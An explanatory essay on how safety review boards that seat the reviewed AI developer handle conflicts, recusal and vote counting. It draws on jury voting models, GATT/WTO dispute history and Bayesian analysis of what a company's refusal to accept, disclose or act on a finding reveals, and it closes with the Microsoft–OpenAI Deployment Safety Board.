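# When the developer sits on the safety board: recusal, voting and the meaning of a refusal

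## Review bodies that include the reviewed company: conflicts, recusal and vote counting

A safety review body is a committee, board or panel that judges whether a product or practice is safe enough to go ahead, or determines what caused a failure. Drug regulators consult such bodies before licensing a medicine, governments use them to investigate plane crashes, and AI companies have begun to create them. A review body usually issues a finding (a conclusion about facts, cause or fault) or a recommendation (a request that some party act in a certain way). The reviewed party is the company, person or state whose system or conduct the body is judging.

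Some AI safety bodies, including the joint Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI, let the company under review vote on the outcome, which a court would not allow. Others depend on the developer for their members, their money or their access to the system. Such bodies need rules for what a member with a conflict of interest may do and for how to count the remaining votes. Outsiders also need a way to interpret the company's response when a finding goes against it.

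### Why the developer gets a seat

The usual reason for including a developer on the body that reviews it is that it knows things nobody else knows. Its engineers ran the tests and remember which odd results they attributed to a bug. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) treats this as the main advantage of an internal board, because its members have contacts across the company and understand its habits, while an outside board may wait longer for the same information.

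A developer can describe a model honestly and still decline to hand over logs or provide an unreleased version for testing. Where no law compels disclosure, an outside board has only what the developer chooses to share. Having a company representative in the room when the board asks at least makes it more awkward for the company to refuse quietly.

A voluntary board requires the company's consent. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external board whose decisions bind them, because it would reduce their independence. A company may agree to a board only if it gets a seat on it.

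Besides voting, a member from the developer hears which colleagues are wavering, can steer the wording of a motion, and learns early what criticism is coming. Colleagues who rely on that member for technical explanations may also struggle to tell when those explanations are slanted in the developer's favor.

### Four kinds of conflict

A member has a conflict of interest if they stand to gain or lose from the board's finding, and the clearest example is an employee of the developer. That employee will probably favour release when the board reviews a system before launch, and blame someone else when it reviews a failure afterwards. Because the other members can predict this bias, they can at least allow for it.

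A commercial partner, such as an investor or a cloud company that resells the model, usually leans the same way because its revenue depends on the same release. It may lean the other way if it would be blamed for a bad product sold under its own brand. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe how startup investors insist on board seats to reduce their risk, and how control of the board then lets them influence the hiring and firing of senior managers.

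Their account of OpenAI also shows how much influence a partner can have without a board seat. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Three days later Microsoft announced that he would help lead its new research lab, and nearly 670 of about 700 OpenAI employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. By 22 November he was chief executive again. No recusal rule would have limited Microsoft's influence, because it didn't depend on a board vote.

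A rival company's bias is harder to predict. The rival gains if the board delays a competitor's release, but it may have to bring its own model to the same board next year, so it might prefer a lenient precedent. A rival on the board can also read papers describing a competitor's unreleased work. Giving up its vote doesn't solve this problem if it can still read the papers, and that access is more valuable than the vote.

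The remaining conflict arises when the developer pays or appoints a member. That member may own no shares and have no view on the release date but still want to keep the position. Axon, the US company that makes Tasers, paid members of its AI ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Schuett and colleagues also cite a report of six-figure salaries at Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content decisions at Facebook and Instagram. Recusal is little use because the conflict extends to every matter that concerns the developer. On a board that reviews a single company, the member would have to withdraw from everything. Any remedy has to come from the rules on appointment, pay and removal.

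### Recusal, abstention, quorum and threshold

Recusal is a conflicted member's withdrawal from a matter. The member may give up only the vote (weak recusal) or also leave the discussion and receive no papers (strong recusal). Recusal is easily confused with abstention, which means taking part in a matter without voting. Schuett and colleagues write that board members with a conflict of interest must abstain, which, read literally, lets those members stay in the room and argue.

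A quorum is the smallest number of members who must be present before the board can vote. The voting threshold is the share of votes that a motion needs to pass. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a ten-member board that decides by simple majority. If the majority is of the whole board, a motion needs six votes. If it is of the members present and seven attend, four votes are enough. Meta's Oversight Board counts members present. A third method counts only members who vote, which leaves out those who attend but abstain. Including them, as a count of members present does, can raise the number of votes a motion needs.

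### A board of seven with two developer seats

Suppose the developer holds two of a board's seven seats, and any motion needs a two-thirds majority. An outside member moves to stop a release, and the developer's two members recuse themselves. If the threshold applies to the full membership, the motion needs five votes (4.67, rounded up), so all five remaining members must agree. If it applies only to those voting, four of the five are enough.

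Suppose the developer's members stay and vote against the motion. It still needs five votes, and only the five outsiders can supply them, so a single dissent among them defeats it. The same is true if the developer's members recuse themselves and the threshold is based on the full membership, because under that rule an absence has the same effect as a vote against. A company that announces its members' recusal may therefore not have changed how many outside votes the motion needs.

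The same recusal costs the developer dearly if the motion runs the other way. Where the board must approve a release before it can happen, two developer votes and three outside votes make the necessary five. Once the developer's members recuse themselves, the release needs all five outsiders under the full-membership count, or four if only votes cast matter. Here is how many of the five outsiders must side with the developer for a release to go ahead, assuming that every outsider votes:

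| The developer's two members | Threshold | Release goes ahead unless the board stops it | No release unless the board approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for release | Two thirds, by either count | 1 | 3 |
| Recuse themselves | Two thirds of all seven | 1 | 5 |
| Recuse themselves | Two thirds of those voting | 2 | 4 |
| Vote for release | Unanimity | 0 | 5 |

The default, meaning what happens if no motion passes, matters at least as much as the threshold. With the two members recused and a full-membership count, changing the default moves the number of outside votes needed to prevent a release from one to five, while changing the method of counting moves it by only one. The default makes the most difference under unanimity, where the developer alone can veto a motion to stop and any one outsider can veto a motion to release. Readers learn little from being told that a board "requires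 a two-thirds majority" unless they also know whether the majority is needed to release or to stop.

A quorum rule can make the default outcome take effect without a vote. If the seven-member board needs six members present and does not count recused members, two recusals leave it unable to act. A developer facing a motion to stop would then do best to recuse itself, which could also make it look scrupulous.

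A larger board helps somewhat. On a board of twenty with the same two developer seats, two thirds of the full membership is fourteen votes, so a motion to stop can pass without the developer's votes even if four of the eighteen outsiders dissent. Schuett and colleagues note more generally that conflicts of interest can have an outsized effect on smaller boards.

### Unanimity and strategic voting

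*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) offers a reason to doubt that a unanimity rule, which gives every outsider a veto over release, is the cautious choice. The paper models a criminal jury, but the model also applies to a vote on release, with "release" in place of "convict" and an unsafe system in place of an innocent defendant.

In the model, each juror privately sees one piece of evidence, which points the right way with a probability above one half. The jurors want the correct verdict and agree on how bad each kind of error is. They vote simultaneously without talking first, and anything short of a unanimous vote to convict is an acquittal. A juror's vote therefore changes the outcome only when everybody else votes to convict, in which case the others have probably seen incriminating evidence. A juror who realizes this has a reason to convict even if their own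 evidence points to innocence.

An example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose each of the five outsiders has evidence that is right 70% of the time, the system is as likely to be safe as unsafe beforehand, and releasing an unsafe system is as bad as blocking a safe one. The developer's two members always vote for release, so their votes carry no information and can be ignored. If the other four outsiders vote honestly and all approve, a member who has seen a warning sign has four good signs and one bad one to weigh. The odds that the system is safe are then (0.7/0.3)³, or nearly 13 to 1. That member should approve despite the warning sign, so the outsiders can't all be expected to vote honestly.

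Members instead vote according to an equilibrium, a pattern from which no member gains by departing. Let s be the chance that a member approves despite a warning sign. Each member then approves a safe system with probability a = 0.7 + 0.3s and an unsafe one with probability b = 0.3 + 0.7s. A member with a warning sign is indifferent between the two votes when (0.3/0.7) × (a/b)⁴ = 1, which gives s of about 0.58. An unsafe system then gets all five approvals 17.8% of the time, and the board holds back 48.8% of safe ones. If three votes out of five were enough, members would have no reason to vote against their own evidence, and each error would happen 16.3% of the time, less often than under unanimity. Unanimity seems safer if we assume that members vote honestly, because all five would then approve an unsafe system only 0.24% of the time.

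People do seem to vote this way, at least in part. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) describes groups of three or six people who faced a jury-like choice in a laboratory. Under a unanimity rule, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction against their own evidence, roughly as the theory predicts. The groups' decisions fitted the theory less well.

Members of real boards also talk before they vote, so they can share warning signs that only one of them has seen. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* defends the unanimity rule by including communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial, both of which simpler models leave out. This seems a good reply for juries, but it is weaker for a board with developer seats. Discussion pools information only when the speakers have a reason to be honest, and the developer's members have the most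 information and also the most to gain. Outside members who can discuss the evidence without the developer in the room are closer to Coughlan's jury, which is an argument for the strong form of recusal.

### How trade disputes changed the default

Governments removed disputing states from the bodies that reviewed trade complaints under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), but left the losing state with a veto. GATT governed much of world trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. According to the WTO's *GATT disputes* (2018), the first complaints went to working parties of five to seven government representatives, including those of the disputing states. During the 1950s governments began to use panels that excluded the disputing states. But a panel's report took effect only if the member states adopted it by consensus, so in practice the losing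 state had to agree.

States used that veto less often than one might expect. Panels and working parties issued 136 reports, and the members adopted 96 of them, about 71%. Of the other 40, the accused state blocked 28. The members never considered nine, only "took note" of two, and left the status of one ambiguous. The adoption rate varied widely over time. Members adopted every report issued in 1970–74, but only 11 of 27 in 1990–95.

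A state that blocks a report may still comply with it. Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa (1993), in *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases*, traced 207 complaints from 1948 to 1989, of which 88 led to a ruling and 68 to a ruling against the accused state. They could establish the outcome in 67 of those 68. In 60, the complaining state got full or partial satisfaction, and in 37 of the 60 the losing state removed the measure completely in direct response to the ruling. The full membership never decided whether to adopt 17 panel rulings, usually because the parties had settled in the meantime, so a lack of adoption is poor evidence of defiance. Hudec and colleagues suggest that a government might accept losing partly because it can blame an unpopular change on GATT law.

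These figures probably overstate how well the system worked, because a state that expects a block may never pursue its complaint. Hudec and colleagues found 27 complaints that governments dropped after an impasse or after giving in to the other side's demands, and judged nine of them legally sound. Withdrawals of all kinds reached 35% of complaints in the 1980s, compared with just under 20% in the 1950s and 1970s. Their data also end just before the slump in adoptions in the early 1990s.

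States had more than one motive for blocking reports. Chang (2007), in *The Evolution and Utilization of the GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement Mechanism*, explains the surge of blocked reports in the 1980s with a model in which the incentive to block depends on how legally controversial the ruling is. If the model is right, a blocked report may reflect a legally doubtful ruling as much as a violation by the state that blocked it.

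Under GATT, members could adopt a panel report only by consensus, so a single objection could block it. The WTO reversed this default, and its members now adopt a report unless all of them object. Since that includes the state that won the case, objections can almost never block a report.

The new rules also let the losing state appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven people, three of whom must hear each case. Member states cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending. Appointments to the body still require consensus, and the United States blocked them, alleging that the body had overstepped its mandate. By December 2019, fewer than three of its members remained. A state that loses before a panel can now block adoption of the report by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case, which trade officials call an appeal "into the void".

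The US used the opening after a panel upheld a Chinese complaint about its tariffs. Its October 2020 statement, reproduced by the Washington International Trade Association (WITA), called the findings legally mistaken, noted that the US had appealed, and concluded that the report "cannot be adopted today". *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) recounts that on 30 January 2026 another panel ruled that tax credits for domestic content in the US Inflation Reduction Act broke WTO rules. The US appealed again. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the US had also just blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal from 130 countries to fill the Appellate Body's empty seats. By 25 September it had done so 100 times, according to *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026).

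Other states have used the same way out, though they did not create it. On 24 February, the EU (2026) complained to the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body that Indonesia's appeal in a dispute over raw materials was "de facto blocking" a final resolution. At the same meeting, the EU called a panel's findings in a different dispute unpersuasive and postponed its detailed objections until an appeal body becomes available.

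Counts of such appeals differ. In Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), the director of the WTO's legal affairs division gave a total of 25, including four in the past year. Wikipedia's *Appellate Body* attributes a figure of 32 by April 2025 to the WTO. Since the earlier total is larger, the two must cover different things. Perhaps the lower one leaves out disputes that the parties later settled.

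Either way, many losing states still decline to use a veto that is freely available to them. A March 2026 WTO notice, carried by EIN Presswire as *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, lists five disputes in two years in which members adopted the panel report without an appeal, and eight more that the parties resolved themselves. The MPIA is an interim arrangement whose members promise each other not to appeal into the void and to use arbitration instead. *Cambodia Joins WTO Appeal Arbitration Arrangement* (McLoone, 2026) reports that it had 62 participants by September, covering over 60% of global trade. The US and Indonesia have not joined, though the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, was still urging Indonesia to do so in *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

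WTO rules still give the accused state a smaller veto at the start of the process. It can block a request for a panel once per complaint, which does little more than delay the case. *US Blocks WTO Review Of Sweeping Tariffs On Brazil* (McLoone, 2026) reports that the US blocked Brazil's request for a panel on American tariffs in November 2026. In July, the EU had objected to a Russian request about the EU's carbon border levy (EU, 2026).

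The 1995 reform removed the veto over reports but left the veto over appointments, so a determined member could still block reports by blocking appointments. A safety board's charter can leave a similar gap if it denies the developer any vote on a finding but still lets it keep a seat empty or decline to open a review.

### Rules proposed for AI ethics boards

Schuett and colleagues address many of these questions for AI companies. They define an ethics board as a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. They list options for its design more often than they recommend one, but they are fairly definite about membership. They say a formation committee with enough time and expertise will often be the right body to choose the first members. The board should then appoint its own successors, because a company that keeps choosing them can change the board's direction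 over time. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and the company should never be able to remove a member over a substantive decision. These rules partly address the appointed member's conflict of interest, though the money still comes from the developer.

Meta puts some distance between itself and the people who decide the cases. It funds a trust and appoints the trustees, the trust funds a separate company, and that company contracts with those people. Both the funding and the appointments still originate with Meta.

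Schuett and colleagues warn that setting a majority or quorum too high could bias a board towards inaction. They don't take the point further, but the seven-member example suggests that the effect depends on the board's powers. A high threshold is a risk if the board can only block a release, because inaction lets the release go ahead, but it is a safeguard if the release needs the board's approval. Schuett and colleagues also want the board to be able to call urgent meetings without a request from the company.

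Whether a decision binds the company depends mostly on the board's legal form. A contract can make an external board's decisions enforceable, but the worst legal consequence for a company that ignores them is liability for breach of contract. An internal board can hardly bind the company, and senior management can disband it. Fan and Nguyen would partly address this with a law requiring every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board of directors. The company could not then abolish the committee, but its members would still be directors of the company under review.

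Schuett and colleagues also mention a contract that lets the company's directors override the ethics board if they reach the same majority that it did. If the ethics board votes five to two to stop a release, about 71% of the directors would have to vote to go ahead. But directors who share an interest in the release may well vote as a bloc, and if they are unanimous, they can override any decision that divided the ethics board.

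Members of a board that can only advise can still object publicly or resign. Google closed its external AI council a week after announcing it, following protests over two appointees. Axon's board lasted three years. In 2022, nine of its eleven members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board.

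## What a refusal can and cannot show

A company that loses a vote on its safety board can still announce that the board was wrong. Self-interest alone could explain the announcement, so it may be neither a further sign of guilt, as critics often assume, nor a sign that the finding was weak, as the company's supporters assume.

A party refuses to concur when it states that it does not accept a finding. It refuses to disclose when it withholds records, access or tests that could check the finding. It refuses to act when it does not do what the body recommends, whatever it thinks of the finding. A company may well dispute a finding in public while it hands over every log and quietly repairs the fault.

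### The odds rule

Bayes' theorem gives the change in belief that a refusal justifies:

odds of fault after the refusal = odds of fault before it × likelihood ratio

The odds of fault are the probability that the party is at fault divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a party at fault would refuse, divided by the probability that a faultless party would. A refusal makes fault more likely if this ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral when it is equally likely whatever the truth, so a refusal is neutral when the ratio is exactly 1.

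As an invented example, suppose a board's findings of fault are right 80% of the time, so 800 of every 1,000 are right. Suppose also that a party refuses to concur 90% of the time if it is at fault and 98% of the time if it is not, since a faultless party that refuses would be both telling the truth and serving its own interest. Then 720 parties at fault and 196 faultless ones refuse. About 79% of those 916 are at fault, so a refusal barely changes the 80% chance that the finding is right. Only 84 parties accept the finding, and 80 of them, or about 95%, are at fault.

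Suppose the board asks for the logs of the failed system, and a party withholds them 60% of the time if it is at fault and 15% of the time if it is not. A party at fault is then four times as likely to withhold, so withholding raises the probability of fault from 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to about 94% (16 to 1). But the logs may contain trade secrets. If these lead a faultless party to withhold half the time, the ratio drops from 4 to 1.2, and withholding raises the probability of fault only to about 83%.

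The table adds the case of a party that hands over its logs, and shows what happens if the board's findings are no better than a coin toss.

| Response (invented figures) | If at fault | If not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of fault, starting from 80% | Chance of fault, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to concur | 90% | 98% | 0.92 | 79% | 48% |
| Accepts the finding | 10% | 2% | 5 | 95% | 83% |
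| Withholds logs, no trade secrets | 60% | 15% | 4 | 94% | 80% |
| Withholds logs, trade secrets | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 83% | 55% |
| Hands over logs, no trade secrets | 40% | 85% | 0.47 | 65% | 32% |

Refusing to concur is weak evidence of innocence here. Refusing to disclose can be strong evidence of fault, but it is much weaker if a party without fault would also have a reason to withhold.

When a company both disputes the finding and withholds its logs, multiplying the ratios for the two responses works only if neither makes the other more likely among companies equally at fault or equally innocent. A legal department that advises against conceding anything will probably also advise against handing anything over. Both refusals may then result from the same legal advice, and counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence.

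### Why a denial carries little information

A company can issue a denial with almost no effort or expense, and it would like outsiders to believe the denial whether or not it is true. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that take no effort or expense to send and that nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose response affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The receiver can learn more as their interests become more alike.

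Suppose a developer knows how serious a defect is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and a board chooses how strictly to restrict the system on the same scale. The board wants the restriction to equal the severity. The developer wants it 0.1 lower, and each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between what it wants and what it gets. The developer can then credibly convey only whether the severity is above or below 0.7. The board responds to "minor" with a restriction of 0.35 and to "serious" with 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer with a defect of exactly 0.7 wants a restriction of 0.6, which is halfway between those responses, so it is indifferent between the two reports. If the defect is worse, the developer wants a restriction closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it admits that the defect is serious.

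The dividing line rises as the developer's interest moves away from the board's. Once the developer wants a restriction 0.25 or more below the severity, the line reaches the top of the scale. The developer would then call every defect minor, so the board would learn nothing from that label.

According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2024), a sender can reveal everything when its interests are identical to the receiver's, but when their interests are directly opposed, the receiver does no better than if the message were meaningless. A company contesting a finding of fault is usually close to the second case, but it also suffers if an unsafe system fails while customers are using it.

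A public denial can also have consequences for the company that makes it. A company that lies to its investors, for example, may face a lawsuit. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from lying without consequences to fully checkable disclosure. A press statement that calls a report "misleading" is close to the first end. A signed statement that a named test took place on a given date deserves more weight because it is much easier to disprove.

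### Parties who believe their own denials

The models above assume that the developer knows whether it was at fault. In practice, its staff may have persuaded themselves that it was not.

In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff had 49 pairs of business students negotiate over a road accident. One student in each pair, chosen at random, played a plaintiff claiming $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Both got the same 27 pages of evidence. They had 30 minutes to settle, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement. If they failed, the award was $30,560, which a judge had already chosen after reading the same file. The students didn't know the amount.

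Before negotiating, each student predicted the judge's award and could earn money or course credit for a close guess. Neither side had private information. Even so, in the 26 pairs that negotiated without further instructions, plaintiffs on average predicted an award $21,783 higher than defendants did, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle.

In the other 23 pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap shrank to $4,676, and only one pair (4%) failed to settle. Warning people about the bias had not worked in the researchers' earlier experiments. Disputants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

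Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, argue that the bias arises because people weigh information selectively. They also found it outside the laboratory, in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

Training doesn't seem to remove this bias. *More Than a Feelin'* describes research in which psychological experts who believed the prosecution had hired them gave criminal defendants higher risk scores. In another study it covers, law students assigned at random to one side of a mock appeal came to see the evidence as strongly supporting that side. ABA Journal's *Lawyers--Especially Men--May Be Too Optimistic About Case Outcomes, Survey Says* reports a survey of 481 American lawyers with cases heading for trial. The researchers asked each lawyer for a minimum goal and later checked the result, and 44% of the lawyers had fallen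 short.

None of these people were judging whether their own company had caused harm, and a real company has other motives, such as avoiding a precedent. The bias could well be stronger when someone's own work is at issue, but these experiments can't show that. They make it plausible, though, that many parties at fault refuse in good faith. This raises the share of parties at fault that refuse, which moves the likelihood ratio up towards 1. It also means that a sincere denial can be false, so an outsider who concludes that the company's engineers believe what they say has learned rather little about whether they are right.

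A board could apply the remedy by asking the developer to write down the strongest evidence against its own position before responding to a finding. If the developer still refuses, it has at least had to consider that evidence.

### Silence about checkable facts

A developer that hands over a log is in a different position from one that issues a denial, because other people can read the log. Milgrom models this with a salesperson who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesperson's best strategy is to disclose everything. Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument.

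In a simple example, five developers have test logs that record one, two, three, four and five serious failures. If all of them keep quiet, a board that knows only this range will assume an average of three failures each. The developers with one and two failures would look better than that if they published, so they do. The board then assumes an average of four for those still silent, so the developer with three publishes too. The average for the last two is 4.5, so the developer with four publishes. Only the developer with five is still silent, and everyone can now work out its number.

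This chain, which economists call unravelling, depends on the board knowing that the logs exist. In Milgrom's basic model the buyer can always tell when the salesperson is holding something back, an assumption he calls extreme. Suppose instead that half of all developers never kept logs, for reasons unrelated to their failures, and that they can't prove it. A silent developer may then have nothing to show, so the board's best estimate for one is about 3.4 failures, well short of five. Developers whose logs show four or five failures therefore stay silent, while those with three or fewer still publish.

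Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the data. The salesperson then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes every omitted item is no better than the worst one reported. A board with two weeks to read ten thousand documents is in a similar position. It may mean little that a developer was "fully cooperative" and supplied hundreds of pages if the developer chose the pages.

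Disclosure can also harm an innocent company, as in the trade-secret example, where the likelihood ratio fell from 4 to 1.2. A board can reduce that harm. For example, it could offer to let an outside expert read the logs under a confidentiality agreement, or let the company black out details that have no bearing on the failure. If the company still refuses, the board learns more from the refusal, because trade secrets explain less of it and the ratio moves back towards 4.

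Courts apply a similar scepticism, known as an adverse inference. In the English case of *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. When the goldsmith would not produce them, the judge told the jury to presume that they were of the finest quality. Milgrom's buyer makes the same worst-case assumption. American federal courts are more careful about lost electronic records, which are more likely to have an innocent explanation. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell a jury to presume that such records were unfavourable only after finding that the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them.

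### Concessions against interest

A biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one, as the political scientist Randall Calvert argued formally in 1985. Advice that goes against the adviser's known bias is hard to explain unless the facts are strong. If a company's safety lead, whose bonus depends on the launch, says the launch should wait, a director should probably take that more seriously than the same advice from an outsider.

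This is why acceptance was so informative in the invented example, with a ratio of 5, although only 84 parties in 1,000 accepted. Microsoft's acceptance of a critical report by a US government board deserves attention for the same reason. American evidence law uses a similar idea. Courts usually exclude hearsay, but Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) allows some statements by an unavailable witness if they ran strongly against the witness's own interest. The rationale is that a reasonable person would make such a statement only if they believed it.

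A concession counts as evidence only if making it leaves the speaker worse off overall. Companies sometimes accept a finding because doing so ends an embarrassing story within a week, or because a regulator has offered better terms in return. Treating an admission as evidence can go badly wrong when the admission earns a large reward, as it can in parole hearings.

### The innocent prisoner's dilemma

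Medwed (2008), in *The Innocent Prisoner's Dilemma*, finds that prisoners who admit the crime have a better chance of parole than those who claim innocence. Utah's parole board explains its decisions on a form that lists complete acceptance of responsibility as a mitigating factor and denial as an aggravating one. Medwed also cites British figures from 2003, when prisoners who maintained their innocence won parole in 24% of cases, compared with 51% of all applications.

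The denials may not account for all of that gap. Prisoners who say they are innocent may also turn down treatment courses, as one Massachusetts man did before DNA testing cleared him. But the courses present innocent prisoners with the same problem, since a person who committed no crime has nothing to be treated for.

An innocent prisoner seeking parole must choose between telling the truth and staying in prison longer, or making a false confession that could ruin any later attempt to overturn the conviction. Pennsylvania's parole board turned Thomas Doswell down four times in eight years because he would not take responsibility for a crime that DNA testing later proved he did not commit. *Parole hearings create dilemma for innocent supplicants* (O'Bannon, 2022), an article in a newspaper written by prisoners at San Quentin, describes the same choice.

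Guilty prisoners have the same incentive to confess as innocent ones and less reason to resist it, so denial should be more common among the innocent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of the prisoners who come before a board are guilty, and that 20% of the guilty and 60% of the innocent deny their guilt. A guilty prisoner is then one third as likely to deny guilt as an innocent one. A denial therefore lowers the probability of guilt from 95% to about 86%, but a board that treats denial as a sign of guilt would raise its estimate.

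Most of the prisoners who deny their crimes in this example are still guilty. Benjamin LaGuer of Massachusetts maintained his innocence for years and lost a parole bid partly because of it, and DNA tests later linked him to the crime. We should expect cases like his if some guilty prisoners also deny their crimes, so one such case doesn't justify inferring guilt from denial.

Medwed gives a fair account of the boards' reasons. They can't reinvestigate a crime, so they leave the question of guilt to the courts. Many psychologists also believe that a prisoner who won't accept responsibility is more likely to offend again. That could be true of guilty prisoners, but it doesn't obviously apply to innocent ones, and a board that presumes guilt can't tell the two apart.

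A safety board would create a mild form of this dilemma if it offered lighter restrictions to companies that accept its findings. If the earlier board, which is right 80% of the time, made this offer, and 60% of parties at fault and 20% of faultless ones accepted, acceptance would raise the probability of fault to 92% rather than 95%. The offer would change the meaning of a refusal more, since a refusal would now lower the probability of fault to about 67%. A board may have good practical reasons to reward acceptance, such as faster repairs, but it should then read a refusal more charitably than before.

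### When refusing to concur points to fault

A refusal to concur counts against a company only if companies at fault refuse more often than faultless ones. This can happen when companies at fault have more to lose by conceding. A company that accepts a mistaken finding about one release may suffer only briefly and pay a small fine. If the finding is correct and the company knows that five other products share the defect, conceding could expose all of them. Suppose that companies at fault refuse 95% of the time, and faultless ones, which want to end the matter, refuse half the time. Companies at fault are then 1.9 times as likely to refuse, so a refusal raises the probability of fault from 80% to about 88%.

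A refusal can also be informative when other parties in a similar position accept. If nine comparable companies have accepted findings from the same board, the tenth can't plausibly claim that any company in its position would have refused. But its refusal doesn't show whether it was at fault. The company may have something worse to hide, or the board may have been wrong only in its case. The other nine may have accepted because they were at fault.

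A company's refusal is easier to interpret when its rivals answered questions or supplied records. A faultless company usually has little to fear from a request that its rivals have already met, so Tesla's silence towards US crash investigators looks worse because its competitors replied. The companies still need to be alike in relevant ways, since a company facing a hundred lawsuits over the same crash has a reason to stay silent that a rival facing none does not.

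### Refusing to act

Failure to follow a recommendation is harder to interpret than a denial or a withheld log. It can suggest innocence, because a company that knows its system is defective has its own reason to repair it before the next failure, while a faultless company may see no point in paying for needless work. It can also suggest fault, because some companies are at fault through neglecting safety and will probably neglect the recommendation as well. An outsider who doesn't know which effect is stronger can't say whether the likelihood ratio is above or below 1.

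What a refusal shows depends partly on how much the recommendation would cost the company. If a repair takes an afternoon, few companies would refuse it merely to save money, so a refusal needs some other explanation. Almost any company would resist withdrawing a flagship product, so refusing to do that is weaker evidence of another motive.

A company can also act without conceding anything. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff in an American federal court can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent. The rule removes one reason for leaving a hazard in place, so a company that can repair a fault without legal risk has a weaker excuse for inaction than one that fears its repair will become evidence.

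An unrepaired hazard can cause another failure, no matter who was to blame for the last one. A board that wants to know whether a system is safe to run should therefore care about a refusal to act, even when the refusal gives no evidence about fault.

### Estimating without known probabilities

Outsiders never know how often guilty and innocent companies refuse. The figures above are invented, and someone who wants a particular answer could pick others. But the method requires only the ratio of the two rates, and a rough range is often enough. If the ratio for withheld logs is between 1.2 and 4, the probability of fault is between 83% and 94%, and either figure might justify an inspection.

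Anyone can count how many similar parties refuse, and that count can narrow the range further. Take the board that is right in 800 of 1,000 findings, and suppose an outsider knows only that 916 parties refused to concur. At most 800 of the 916 (87%) can be at fault, and at least 716 (78%) must be, since only 200 parties are faultless. So when nearly everyone refuses, an outsider can tell that a refusal means little without knowing how often each group refuses. If only 250 parties refused, the share at fault could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. A rare refusal might therefore be strong evidence for or against fault, and the outsider would need other information to tell which.

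A company's past record can help show how much weight its denial deserves. If it has disputed every finding made against it, one more denial is close to neutral evidence. A company that conceded the findings later evidence confirmed, and disputed only those that proved wrong, deserves some belief when it disputes another. Few companies will have faced more than a handful of findings, so the record can rule out extreme estimates but can't establish a precise ratio.

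The reasons a company gives for refusing may be the most useful guide, because they can be specific enough to check. Any company could say "We disagree with the board's characterization", but a third party can confirm in an afternoon a claim such as "The board tested the March version, and the failure occurred in the June version." If the claim holds up, the board's finding is less likely to be right. If a company has the records that would support its objection and still offers only general disagreement, the sceptical reading in Milgrom's model applies to the missing detail.

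The reasons given for a refusal also need caution, because people select evidence without noticing. A company's list of ten errors in a report may be accurate without undermining the central finding. The test is whether the finding would still hold if every listed error were corrected, and an outsider can often judge that without knowing anything about the company's motives.

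## The joint Microsoft and OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board to review new AI models before release, and both companies make money from those models. OpenAI builds them on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft sells access to them, uses them in its own products, and has put over $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. The board is the closest example among AI review bodies of one run by the companies under review.

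### What triggers a review and what it covers

Microsoft (2023) described the Deployment Safety Board in a statement prepared for that year's UK AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model needs a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in another product. Microsoft's description of the board doesn't specify the thresholds.

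A review includes "model capability discovery", or finding out what the model can do. Teams at the two companies document how they identified, measured and reduced the risks. Where appropriate, they add results from outside evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The board therefore relies on documents written by the companies it is judging, much like the buyer in Milgrom's model, who sees only the data the salesperson selects.

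Microsoft also runs its own later review of the model as part of a finished product. For Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, Microsoft added content filters and limited conversation length. A model could therefore skip the joint board and still get some safety review inside Microsoft.

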